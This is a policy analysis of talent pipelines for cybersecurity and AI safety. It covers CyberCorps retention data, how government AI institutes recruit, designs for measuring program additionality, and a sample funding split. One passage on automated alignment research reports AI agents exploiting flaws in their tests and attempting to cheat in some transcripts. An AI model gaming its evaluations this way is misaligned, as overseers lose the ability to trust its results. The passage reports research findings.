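Agencies advertised at least 75 posts through the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program in 2023 and 31 in 2024, according to GAO. Staff submitted 634 applications, but only eight people completed the process, so agencies filled fewer than one post in thirteen. GAO found no posts after 2024, and OPM doesn't plan to spend anything further on the program, which expires in June 2027. GAO may have missed some posts that agencies advertised themselves, because the Department of War's page *Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program* invited applications until April 24, 2026.

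Several practical problems contributed. Many applicants hadn't got their own agency's approval before applying, and some were contractors, who weren't eligible. Most of the posts were too senior for people who wanted to learn. Counting a post once for each pay grade it was offered at, 104 were at GS-12 or above, the level of an experienced specialist, and only five were at GS-9, which suits someone a few years into a career. Managers and personnel staff often hadn't heard of the program.

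A deeper problem is that most of the burden fell on the home agency. It lost a specialist for up to a year, had to cover their work, and got back someone who might now have friends and a job offer at another agency. OPM found that managers thought internal rotations were easier to arrange. It recommended that OPM reward agencies for sending people, but OPM hadn't acted on this because it was reassessing its priorities.

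Rotations could be more useful in AI safety, where a few companies hold most of the knowledge about training the largest models. A government evaluator who spent six months at an AI company would understand those models better, and a company researcher on loan to a government institute could teach its staff. The funder would need to pay the home organization for a replacement, and the hosts would need to offer some places to junior people. A researcher on loan from a company shouldn't test models made by their employer or its competitors, which would rule out much of the most interesting work at an evaluation institute.

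### How government AI institutes recruit

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, solved the pay problem more simply than DHS. It keeps the civil service salary and adds an allowance for technical skills. In its advertisements from 2024 and 2025, total pay ran from about £65,000 for junior researchers to about £145,000 for the most senior (roughly $85,000 to $190,000). The allowance made up nearly half of a junior researcher's total pay. The institute began as a taskforce in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. DHS's talent system hired 189 people in its first two and a half years, in a department with nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies.

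The comparison is somewhat unfair to DHS, because the British institute was a new organization with one purpose and strong political support. The institute also recruited for itself, whereas DHS had to persuade managers in several agencies to use unfamiliar rules. Still, designing an allowance on top of an existing pay scale takes far less time than designing a new personnel system.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is much smaller, with dozens of staff in 2025. Federal rules capped most salaries at about $195,000 that year. AI companies offer much more. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for safety researchers typically listed base salaries above $300,000, before shares. A 25 percent bonus, CISA's highest rate, would have raised a salary at the federal cap to only about $244,000.

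Government therefore has to attract people for reasons other than money, and it can do so. In February 2024 DHS announced an AI Corps of 50 specialists, recruited partly from technology companies. More than 6,000 people applied. By late June seven had started and 19 were in the final steps of hiring, which is quick by the department's standards. However, the corps mostly helps the department use AI, and safety is only part of its work.

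Hysen had earlier helped found the US Digital Service, which recruits technologists for government "tours of duty". An AI institute could openly offer the same: two or three years with access to unreleased models and public decisions, after which people leave for better-paid work. This makes recruitment easier but means the institute has to train more people. With 100 staff who stay two years on average, it must hire 50 people a year. If each takes six months to become useful, the institute loses 25 person-years of work annually. If they stay four years, it needs 25 new people a year and loses half as much work.

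### How many beginners the field can take

Nobody publishes a count of the junior posts that AI safety groups open each year, but McAleese's figures give a rough range. If a field of 1,100 people keeps growing by 40 percent a year and 10 percent of its people leave, it needs 440 new people and 110 replacements, or 550 hires. If 9.5 percent of those hires were entry-level, the share found in US cybersecurity postings, there would be about 52 junior posts. If the share were 40 percent, there would be 220. Both estimates exceed the 19 openings in the earlier example, which assumed only 200 funded vacancies. But MATS alone planned to train 120 people in the summer of 2026, more than twice the lower estimate for the whole year.

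Small organizations often run out of supervisors for these posts before they run out of money. For example, a nonprofit with 12 researchers, four of them senior, might want to hire eight beginners at a full cost of $150,000 each per year. This would cost $1.2 million a year and increase its research staff by two-thirds. If each beginner needs five hours of a senior researcher's time a week, each senior researcher would lose a quarter of their time, and the total loss would equal one full-time senior researcher. The nonprofit might accept this if the beginners stay, but it would not be worthwhile if an AI company hired them after a year.

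Employers also need to divide work into pieces that a beginner can do. A security team can hand over one school's alerts, and an evaluation team can hand over one set of tests. An alignment team often has less work to hand over, and AI agents can now run many of the experiments that new researchers once started with. Employers who protect model parameters also have to vet newcomers before giving them access to anything important. They could start vetting students in their final year to shorten the wait after graduation.

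Cybersecurity programs have tried to remedy most of these limits, with uneven results. Teaching centers shift supervision to a university and seem promising, but they lack outcome data. Pools of pre-assessed candidates saved DHS little time because choosing people wasn't the slow part of hiring. Higher pay attracted many applicants, but clearances and managers still held up hiring. None of these programs paid employers directly for the time their senior staff spent on beginners.

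A funder could do that in AI safety. Suppose it covers a beginner's full cost of $150,000 a year for two years and pays the host for five hours a week of a supervisor who costs $200,000 a year. Supervision adds $25,000 a year, so the total is $350,000 for each beginner. That is twice the price of a two-year scholarship at Michigan Tech, but it buys two years of work and can't leave a graduate with a debt and no job. The host should commit in advance to paying a third-year salary if the beginner does well. Otherwise the grant will end just as the beginner becomes useful, and a company that paid nothing toward the training can hire them.

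## Measuring whether a program works

Whether a grant for a beginner's training or first job looks successful depends on what the funder counts. Output is the number of people a program trains. Outcome is the number of those people who then work in the field. Additionality is the number who work in the field but would not have done so without the program. CyberCorps has placed most of its graduates in qualifying jobs, but nobody knows how many of them would have gone into government security work without the scholarship.

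A program can raise its placement rate while reducing its additionality, the number of people who enter the field because of the program. Suppose 90 percent of strong candidates already set on the field would enter it with training, and 80 percent would enter it without. For career changers, the figures are 60 and 25 percent. Admitting 100 strong candidates gives the higher placement rate but adds only 10 people to the field, while admitting 100 career changers adds 35. A funder could still reasonably prefer the strong candidates because they may do better work, but the placement rate doesn't help with that choice.

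### The CyberCorps evaluation

OPM's assessment branch finished a five-year evaluation of CyberCorps in 2025. The evaluators held focus groups, surveyed students and graduates every year, visited universities, and interviewed scholars and staff. NSF calls the evaluation team independent, though OPM helps run the program.

Employers were very positive about CyberCorps graduates and interns. Seventy-two percent of supervisors rated the graduates above others in similar jobs, 70 percent thought the interns outperformed comparable interns, and 92 percent were satisfied with the interns. Among colleagues who weren't supervisors, 86 percent had heard favorable reports of the graduates from supervisors, but this evidence is weaker because it is secondhand.

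The 72 percent is the share of supervisors who saw a difference, so it doesn't measure how large the difference was. It also doesn't show that the program caused the difference, because the evaluation had no comparison group to separate the program's effect from the effect of choosing able students who wanted to work in government.

Comparing scholars with classmates who paid for the same degree would be an inexpensive improvement. If supervisors rated the two groups equally, there would be little reason to credit the scholarship for the quality of its graduates. But even a real difference in quality would not show additionality, because an excellent analyst might have joined the NSA without a scholarship.

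### How long graduates stay

Congress requires NSF to publish how long graduates stay in the positions they enter after university. The table gives the results of the 2024 surveys. NSF prints a total of 187 for the recent finishers, but its rows add up to 184, so the percentages here are out of 184.

| Time in first position | Finished service within the past year (184 people) | Finished service one to eight years earlier (440 people) |
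|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| 1 to 2 years | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| 2 to 3 years | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| 4 years or more | 4.3% | 32.0% |

Almost half of the earlier finishers spent less than three years in their first position. The table measures time in a position, not time in government, so this doesn't mean that the government loses almost half of its scholars within three years. A promotion within the same career ladder doesn't end the count, but a move to a different post with the same employer does. For example, an NSA analyst who became a team leader after 18 months and stayed at the agency for 20 years would appear in the second row.

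The table also mixes people who have left their first position with people who are still in it. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* had a separate row for the second group, who made up 51.6 percent of recent finishers and 31.3 percent of earlier ones. The 2025 report dropped that row, so someone still in a post after two and a half years is now counted the same way as someone who quit at that point.

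This leaves out the total number of years scholars work in government. Funders need that figure most because it largely determines what each year of service costs.

A funder also has to decide in advance which careers count as successes. Under a measure of government retention, Dan Guido, a member of the CyberCorps Hall of Fame, would count as a loss. He interned at the NSA and worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then founded Trail of Bits, a security company with 80 engineers that has worked on more than a dozen Pentagon programs.

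### Who answers the surveys

In a 2022 audit of CyberCorps, GAO found that 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered the program's surveys between 2014 and 2019. These surveys were OPM's only way of measuring retention, and GAO judged the response rate too low to show how long graduates stayed in government. Graduates who have finished their service face no penalty for ignoring a survey, and OPM officials weren't sure what they could do about it.

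A survey with a 40 percent response rate can give a very inaccurate estimate of retention. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 graduates answer and 320 of them still work in government. Retention among those who answered is 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32 percent, if everyone who didn't answer has left, to 92 percent, if they have all stayed. People who have moved to industry are probably less likely to reply, so the true rate is more likely to be below 80 percent than above it.

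The 2024 response rate may have been even lower among people who finished their service some time ago. About 2,200 scholars who enrolled between 2012 and 2019 found qualifying jobs, and most of them would have finished their service one to eight years before the survey. If so, the 440 who answered are about a fifth of the group.

Federal employment records would show whether a graduate is still on the federal payroll. OPM told GAO that it hadn't used such data because of their limitations. The records would probably miss staff at the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, research centers and state governments, which together have hired more than half of the scholars placed. Even partial records would be a useful check on the surveys, because they don't depend on who replies.

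Progress since the audit has been slow. By April 2024, GAO had closed one of its five recommendations, after OPM set a timetable for collecting proof of employment from scholars every year until their service ends. The recommendation to publish how long graduates stay was still open. NSF had expected to start collecting this information through its student portal in fiscal year 2024, but did not get the approval it needed until May 2025, too late to include any data in the 2025 report.

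### Evidence from medicine

Governments also pay for medical training in return for work in places that are short of doctors, and researchers have studied these programs far more closely than CyberCorps. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies, 34 of them from the United States. Across 25 programs, an estimated 71 percent of participants had fulfilled their obligation or were doing so, with a range of 33 to 100 percent.

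Many of the studies compared participants with other doctors, and the results depended on what the researchers meant by staying.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants more likely | Participants less likely | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the area of the first job | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Working in any underserved area | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

One likely reason is that doctors with an obligation have less choice about where they start, so they leave an unsuitable town but often move to another that needs them. For cybersecurity, this suggests that time in the first job is a poor guide to how long someone stays in public service.

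The first row of the table may be slightly too pessimistic. *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* describes a large study of American state programs in which 71 percent of doctors with an obligation were still in their practices after four years, compared with 61 percent of other doctors. After eight years, the figures were 55 and 52 percent. Bärnighausen and Bloom appear to count the same study among the six with lower retention.

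The second row may be too optimistic, because the studies left out people who took the money and never served. Suppose 100 doctors sign up, 71 serve, and 60 percent of those 71 still work in underserved areas ten years later, compared with 50 percent of other doctors. The program then seems to be 10 points ahead. But if none of the 29 who dropped out works in such an area, only 43 of the original 100 do, which puts the program 7 points behind.

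Selection is the larger problem, since doctors who already want to work in poor or rural areas are the most likely to accept money to do so. All 43 studies were observational. Two of them measured doctors' intentions before they joined a program and still found that participants were more likely to work in underserved areas afterwards. These two studies are the review's best evidence that the programs had an effect, but Bärnighausen and Bloom conclude that unmeasured differences could still explain the results.

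Only a few studies tested whether a program had increased the total number of doctors in underserved areas. One estimated that abolishing the National Health Service Corps, the main American program, would reduce the supply of doctors in those areas by 10 to 11 percent. It modeled where doctors would have worked without the program, and the model relied on the debatable assumption that a student's choice of medical school is unrelated to where they want to practice. In northern Ontario, one study attributed an increase in doctors up to 1972 to a program, but another found that by 1986 the region's supply of doctors had not improved relative to the rest of the province.

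Later research is just as mixed. *Interventions for health workforce retention in rural and remote areas* reports that foreign doctors who worked in rural Nebraska in return for a visa waiver were almost four times as likely to leave as doctors whose loans the state repaid. More than half of the doctors with repaid loans were still there 17 years later. *A Contract-based System for Physician Practice in Their Home Region in Japan* reports that about 97 percent of Jichi Medical University's graduates completed a nine-year obligation and about 70 percent then stayed in their home prefecture. Many of them might have settled near home anyway.

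In Thailand, *Rural retention of doctors graduating from the rural medical education project* found that 29 percent of doctors from a special rural track still worked in rural hospitals, compared with 18 percent of doctors from the normal track. Poor records can easily undermine an evaluation. *Effectiveness of return-of-service schemes for human resources for health retention*, a study of four southern African countries, identified 5,616 people whom governments had funded but had full data on only 1,056, of whom 22 percent had served longer than required.

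The review also reports that American state programs that signed up doctors after their training had significantly higher completion rates than those that signed up students. This gives some support to repaying graduates' loans instead of funding degrees in advance. However, people who are about to start work know better what they want, so selection may explain this result too.

### Designs that could measure additionality

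To measure additionality, an evaluator needs a group of people who resemble the trainees but didn't get the training. Bärnighausen and Bloom thought it would be impossible to assign individuals to such programs at random, because taking part is a choice. But a program with more good applicants than places can assign offers at random and let applicants choose whether to accept.

A program can combine selection with a lottery. With 100 places, it could admit its 70 favorite applicants as usual, then draw lots among the next 60 for the remaining 30 places. If selectors can't tell those 60 apart, the program loses almost nothing by choosing among them at random. Any large difference between the winners' and losers' careers is probably due to the program, because chance alone decided which of them got in.

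The evaluator has to compare everyone offered a place with everyone refused one, including winners who decline and losers who get in later. Dropping these people would bring selection back. The effect of the training itself is then

effect = (share entering the field among winners − share among losers) ÷ (share trained among winners − share trained among losers)

Suppose that 60 percent of winners and 36 percent of losers enter the field, and that 90 percent of winners and 10 percent of losers take the training. The effect of the training is the difference in entry rates, 24 percentage points, divided by the difference in the share who took the training, 0.8, which gives 30 percentage points.

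A program that ranks its applicants by score can instead compare people just above and just below its cut-off. If everyone with 70 points or more gets in, applicants with 69 and 70 points should be almost equally able, so a jump in career outcomes at 70 points is probably due to the program. This works only if selectors stick to the cut-off. It also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, but those are the people who would get in if a funder paid for more places.

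The cheapest method is to compare participants with rejected applicants. They are usually weaker than those who got in, which makes the program look more effective than it is. Evaluators can reduce this bias by including only rejected applicants who reached the final stage and by adjusting for previous experience.

### The cost of one additional worker

Suppose a program trains 100 people at $50,000 each. Three years later, 80 of them work in the field, as do 50 of 100 similar applicants the program rejected.

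| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Output (trained) | 100 | $50,000 |
| Outcome (working in the field) | 80 | $62,500 |
| Additionality (80 − 50) | 30 | about $167,000 |

The $5 million program costs more than three times as much per additional worker as per trainee. If the rejected applicants were somewhat weaker than the trainees, and 65 trainees would have entered the field without help, the program added only 15 people, at $333,000 each.

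Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about 17 to 43 people, so each additional worker could plausibly cost from $118,000 to $287,000. A funder choosing between programs estimated to cost $150,000 and $180,000 per additional worker shouldn't assume that the first is more cost-effective.

The result can also depend on when it is measured. If 15 more of the rejected applicants entered the field in the fourth year, the program would have added 15 people permanently and brought another 15 in earlier. That is still valuable in a field that needs people quickly, but less valuable than adding all 30 permanently.

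None of these designs detects displacement. Suppose employers had 130 openings and would have filled them all without the program. If trainees took 80 and rejected applicants took 50, the comparison would show 30 additional workers, even though the program only changed who got the jobs. Evaluators should also ask employers whether they would have left the post empty if they hadn't hired the trainee. The risk of displacement is greatest where junior posts are scarce, as they probably are in AI safety.

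### Which AI safety programs could do this

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs that include MATS, ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot Impact, found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Several have asked participants to estimate how much the program affected them. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done otherwise, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent mentioned it with one. Participants could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 percent thought they might have done independent alignment research that winter anyway. These answers cover only one winter, so they are weak evidence of the program's effect on careers.

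MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and warns that their views of its impact are not a controlled estimate, partly because the 123 respondents were mostly engaged or successful. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned, Arb Research looked up participants' careers and estimated that 5 to 10 percent plausibly become AI safety researchers. It still had to judge who would have succeeded without the camp.

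The size of a program limits what it can learn. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, an evaluator needs roughly

people in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share who enter the field. If p is 65 percent, detecting a 30-point difference takes about 40 people in each group, a 20-point difference about 91, and a 10-point difference about 364.

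MATS is best placed to run a lottery because it turns away most of its applicants. Its mentors choose their own participants, so 30 mentors could each name two near-equal candidates for one place and let MATS draw lots between them. After three rounds, there would be 90 admitted and 90 rejected candidates to compare.

Comparing applicants just above and just below MATS's existing cut-off would be much less useful. In summer 2026 MATS scored applications centrally for the first time and used the score to decide who reached the last stage. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked almost none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who got through in the regular way. People just above the cut-off therefore had almost no better chance of a place than people just below it, so the two groups' careers would look alike even if the program were excellent. Comparing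 the last candidates each mentor admitted with the first who missed out would work better.

The table uses assumed costs of $60 per person for two half-hour searches (one and three years later), a $50 payment for answering a short questionnaire, and $15,000 for a month of an evaluator's time. The training costs are the rough estimates given earlier for each program.

| Program | Design | People followed | Cost of study | Share of training cost |
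|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Lottery for 30 places in each of three rounds | 180 | about $35,000 | at most 0.4% |
| ARENA | Lottery for 10 places in each of nine rounds | 180 | about $35,000 | about 1.3% |
| SPAR | 100 participants and 100 applicants who narrowly missed out | 200 | about $37,000 | 18% or more |

ARENA would need years to run nine rounds, so it should probably pool its lottery with those of similar bootcamps. SPAR's study looks expensive only because SPAR's training is cheap, and a funder that supports several programs could reasonably pay for it. The Anthropic Fellows Program could afford any of these designs, since one fellow costs more than all three studies combined, but it would have to count jobs at other organizations as successes.

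BlueDot Impact would find its effect on careers hardest to measure, because few people change career after a short course. If 3 percent of its participants and 2 percent of a comparison group entered the field, detecting the difference would take about 3,900 people in each group, and following them would cost almost $900,000. BlueDot could instead randomly assign applicants to start now or in six months, and count how many in each group apply to a mentored program in the meantime. Detecting a rise from 15 to 20 percent would take about 920 people in each group. With the applicants' permission, the mentored programs could check their own application records at almost no cost.

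CyberCorps could run a larger lottery than any of them. If universities had filled a fifth of their 477 places in 2024 by lottery, there would be about 95 winners and, with enough good applicants, as many losers. OPM could check federal employment records for both groups, which would at least show who was working for civilian agencies.

Many AI safety applicants who lose a lottery for one program will go to another. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10 percent had done another fellowship afterwards. Two programs can therefore claim credit for the same researcher. A lottery at one program measures what that program adds beyond the alternatives, which is what its funder needs to know, but it would understate the effect of closing all the programs at once.

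All these studies depend on finding rejected applicants later, which a program can't do if it has deleted their details. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers organizers templates for rejection letters. Organizers could also ask on the application form for permission to contact applicants again after one year and after three.

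## Choosing a mix of programs for AI safety and security

No AI safety program has published a comparison showing how many people it adds to the field. Funders who must spend now therefore have to rely on evidence from cybersecurity programs, which applies to some AI safety jobs much better than others.

### Where the comparison holds

The table sets out the three main types of work. The numbers of posts are rough, especially in the last two columns.

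| | AI security engineering | Evaluation and government oversight | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the skills settled? | Mostly | Partly, because testing methods change with the models | General research skills are, but specific ones date within a year or two |
| Who employs people? | AI companies and any large organization that runs AI | Government institutes, a few nonprofits, AI companies | A few AI companies, nonprofits and universities |
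| How many posts? | About 2,400 US advertisements in nine months of 2026 | Perhaps 200 to 300 people in 2025 | Perhaps 500 people in 2025 |
| How long is the training? | Months for a security engineer, two to four years for a beginner | Months for a scientist, longer to learn how government works | Several years to work without supervision |

AI security engineering is the closest match. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field. It cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills, but found very few programs that train people for this work. Many of the 2,400 advertisements are probably for protecting ordinary products, so a program that wants its graduates to guard model parameters has to choose the employers as well as the syllabus.

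Evaluation and oversight jobs need a different mix of programs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who thought that many technically strong candidates didn't understand which agencies exist or how officials make policy. People learn this mostly by working inside government. Żurek adds that such jobs often tie people to Washington or Brussels and may require citizenship, a clearance or a law degree. A service scholarship with internships suits these jobs better than it suits any other part of AI safety. However, Kertai (2026) reports in *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key* that agencies often lack clear guidance on how to classify AI security roles, so a graduate may not find the kind of job the scholarship was meant for.

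Alignment research already has a large supply of beginners. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than a third of the number who graduated from CyberCorps in 24 years. If the field opens 52 to 220 junior posts a year, as the 2025 headcount suggests, there are 9 to 48 fellows for each, though some don't want a job yet and some attend two programs. Funding is also growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. But even if junior posts had tripled along with funding, there would still be at least three fellows for each.

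Follow-up figures from a small MATS group show the same shortage of jobs. MATS reports that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of a 2024 program, but 33 percent were doing independent research and only 6 percent had jobs at technical safety organizations. The percentages fit a group of 18, so the 6 percent is probably one person.

The best argument for copying cybersecurity programs is that most of their failures had little to do with cybersecurity. Agencies froze hiring after students had signed contracts, managers ignored candidates who had already passed the tests, and evaluators never set up comparison groups. An AI safety program could repeat all of these mistakes, and avoiding them takes few resources. Employers also increasingly use shared frameworks to define security roles. In a 2026 survey, 56 percent of organizations used the NICE Framework or its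 European counterpart for this purpose, up from 46 percent a year earlier (Intelligent CISO, 2026).

However, cybersecurity programs assume that a trained beginner can do useful routine work. This is true of network analysts and probably of engineers who guard model parameters. Alignment teams have little routine work and mainly lack people who can choose good research questions, and cybersecurity programs provide almost no evidence about how to develop them. The institutional lessons therefore apply to all three types of work, but the training model applies only to AI security and some government jobs.

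### People who move to making AI more capable

Some trainees will end up doing capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful. This work pays well and uses many of the same skills as safety work, so a safety program could speed up the AI development its funders worry about. Past funding has raised similar concerns. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's May 2026 appeal for applicants, wrote that the funder's old grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

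Estimates of the share of alumni who move into capabilities work range from 1 to 11 percent. In 2024, 1.4 percent of MATS alumni who answered a survey were working on capabilities. MATS later issued a correction saying that this figure left out two of the three people it knew of. The percentage implies about 70 respondents, so counting all three would give about 4 percent. The compiler of the alumni data on nine fellowships estimated that about 30 of some 650 people, or 5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A later tally of MATS alumni found one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, or 11 percent of the two groups combined.

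Even at the highest of these figures, a program would expand the safety workforce by a much larger percentage than the capabilities workforce. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety (both numbers are invented). A program that sends eight people into safety and one into capabilities raises the safety workforce by 0.8 percent and the capabilities workforce by 0.01 percent. Some of the people who go into capabilities would have done so without the program.

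The margin is less secure than it looks, because job titles don't show what effect the work has. MATS's interviewees described jobs at AI companies in which engineers make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. The surveys also don't cover everyone. A 2025 MATS table lists at least half of the respondents in every cohort under "frontier lab", but in the accompanying text MATS describes most of them as working for AI safety organizations, so it is unclear what the table counts.

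A funder can limit the risk by choosing what to teach. Learning to run training experiments prepares someone to help train a larger model far more than learning to control access to parameter files does. Follow-up surveys should also record which team a person works on, not just which company.

### Whether AI will do the work first

In the summer of 2025, AI agents failed at a fairly ordinary safety engineering task. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, gave eight consulting firms three days to extend an existing program with a method that removes knowledge from a model in stages. Three firms scored above 90 percent. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored between 30 and 40 percent on the same task.

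Agents were doing much better by April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The score runs from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as if the strong model had learned from correct answers). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. That is less than half the cost of one additional MATS fellow, which co-executive director Ryan Kidd puts at $40,800.

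In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* extended this to ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. On deception, agents closed 85 percent of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favored the agents. In a more informative test, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours repairing an early version of a stronger one. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

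These tasks all came with a score that a computer could calculate. The agents were less impressive outside that setting. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also exploited flaws in the tests. On the math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Someone still has to design tests that resist cheating, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. It is unclear how long people will do this work, though, since Anthropic used Claude to look for the cheating.

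Security work is changing in a similar way. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes people setting goals and limits while agents carry out the work. The jobs AI is cutting are mostly entry-level, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). The survey it covers found that the share of organizations with demand for new specialist roles had risen from 23 to 53 percent. SANS Institute (2026), which ran the survey and sells security training, reports that 60 percent of organizations think their teams lack the right skills.

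A training program has to be short enough for its graduates to be useful before the work changes again. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd cited a forecast of a 20 percent chance of human-level general AI by 2028, with a median of mid-2033. The table uses a chance that rises evenly between those dates.

| Training that starts in 2027 | At work from | Chance that general AI comes first |
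|---|---|---|
| Three-month course for a security engineer | 2027 | Under 20% |
| Two-year master's degree | Mid-2029 | About 23% |
| Five-year doctorate | Mid-2032 | About 43% |

The true risk is probably higher, because AI can take over a particular job years before it can do everything, as the results on gradable research show. Coefficient Giving also writes that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. A doctoral student does research during the program, so the years before 2032 aren't wasted. A master's student who owes two years of service after the degree is in a worse position, because the chance reaches about 37 percent by the time the obligation ends.

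The usual reply is that automation makes good people more valuable. People interviewed by MATS said that senior engineers catch bad code from AI agents, while junior engineers often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for people with judgment about what to study to grow. These expectations are a reason to keep training people, but they weaken the case for training many of them to do well-defined tasks.

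### A few experienced people or many beginners

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says its main limit is now staff time rather than money, and it especially wants to hire experienced people. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organization led by an established researcher, Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

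The hiring managers MATS interviewed similarly said that supervisors are scarce, so organizations hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more. MATS mostly trains junior researchers, so it has little to gain from reporting that the field can't absorb them, which makes the finding more credible. But MATS is also raising money for a residency for senior researchers, which the finding could help justify, and its 23 interviews may not represent the whole field.

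Even people who hire disagree about how much experience a new hire needs. The Coefficient Giving appeal estimated that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that someone at the funder had earlier asked for about six years of experience, and that appeals like this lead thousands of able people to apply for jobs they can't get. The appeal's author answered that several recent hires had come straight from university and done well, but that the team could hire only a limited number of them before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that those hires had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

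The best argument for admitting many people is that nobody can reliably pick the future leaders. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, both as they had seemed at the start and as they turned out. The two strongest had initially looked "somewhat above average" and "below average", so a program that took only the most promising would have missed both. These are one person's ratings, partly from memory, but they match Żurek's observation that even the best assessments of candidates predict performance only moderately well. Broad programs also bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60 percent of several hundred people in the field named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their path.

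A funder can accept both arguments by spending little on each person at first and much more later. Introductory courses and part-time projects cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per person, so the funder can be wrong about most participants. Supervised posts cost hundreds of thousands, so they should go to people whose work someone has already seen.

Experienced people from outside the field could partly ease the talent shortage. Schons and colleagues estimated that about 1,100 capable machine learning researchers work at 403 consulting firms, with a plausible range from about 250 to 3,200. Five of the eight firms in their trial earned at least a conditional recommendation, at prices from $45 to $350 an hour. At $200 an hour, one consultant would cost about $360,000 a year. But even the good firms wanted a senior safety researcher to set the goals, so hiring consultants doesn't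 remove the shortage of people who can do that.

### Splitting $50 million

A budget of $50 million over five years is large for this purpose, since the audit of 17 programs estimates that all spending on AI safety talent so far is at least $70 million. The first version of the budget divides the money almost equally among four programs.

| Program | Cost per person | People | Share who start work in the field |
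|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year service scholarship | $173,000 | 72 (24 a year in years 1 to 3) | 88%, within a year of graduating |
| Mentored research fellowship | $40,800 | 300 (60 a year) | 60%, in the same year |
| Retraining an experienced security engineer | $60,000 | 200 (40 a year) | 60%, in the same year |
| Two-year junior post with paid supervision | $350,000 | 36 (9 a year in years 1 to 4) | 100% |

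The scholarship figures come from Michigan Tech and CyberCorps. The fellowship cost comes from Kidd and seems realistic for the ten-week program that MATS (2026) advertises. That program's stipend and computing come to about $30,000 before housing, meals and travel. The 60 percent rate for fellows is the MATS figure rounded down, so it includes independent researchers. The retraining cost is an assumed $20,000 for a course plus $40,000 to replace three months' salary. The 60 percent rate for retraining is a guess, for lack of published rates.

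We also assume that scholars stay through their two years of service, that three in four junior staff stay in the field when their grant ends, and that otherwise 10 percent of people leave each year. Together, the four programs cost $49.3 million, which leaves about $700,000 to follow up with participants and rejected applicants.

In the freeze scenario, governments hire nobody in years 3 and 4. Half of the scholars waiting for a qualifying job take one in year 5, and the rest go elsewhere. The freeze also cuts fellows' new jobs by a tenth and engineers' by a quarter in those two years. In the other scenario, half of all junior posts disappear from year 2 onward because AI does the work. That halves the share of fellows and scholars who find jobs and the share of junior staff who stay after their grants, but it doesn't affect experienced engineers. The table counts people working in the field.

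| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3, freeze | Year 3, half the junior posts | Year 5 | Year 5, freeze | Year 5, half the junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars | 0 | 21 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 42 | 32 |
| Fellows | 36 | 98 | 94 | 63 | 147 | 141 | 86 |
| Retrained engineers | 24 | 65 | 59 | 65 | 98 | 88 | 98 |
| Junior posts | 9 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
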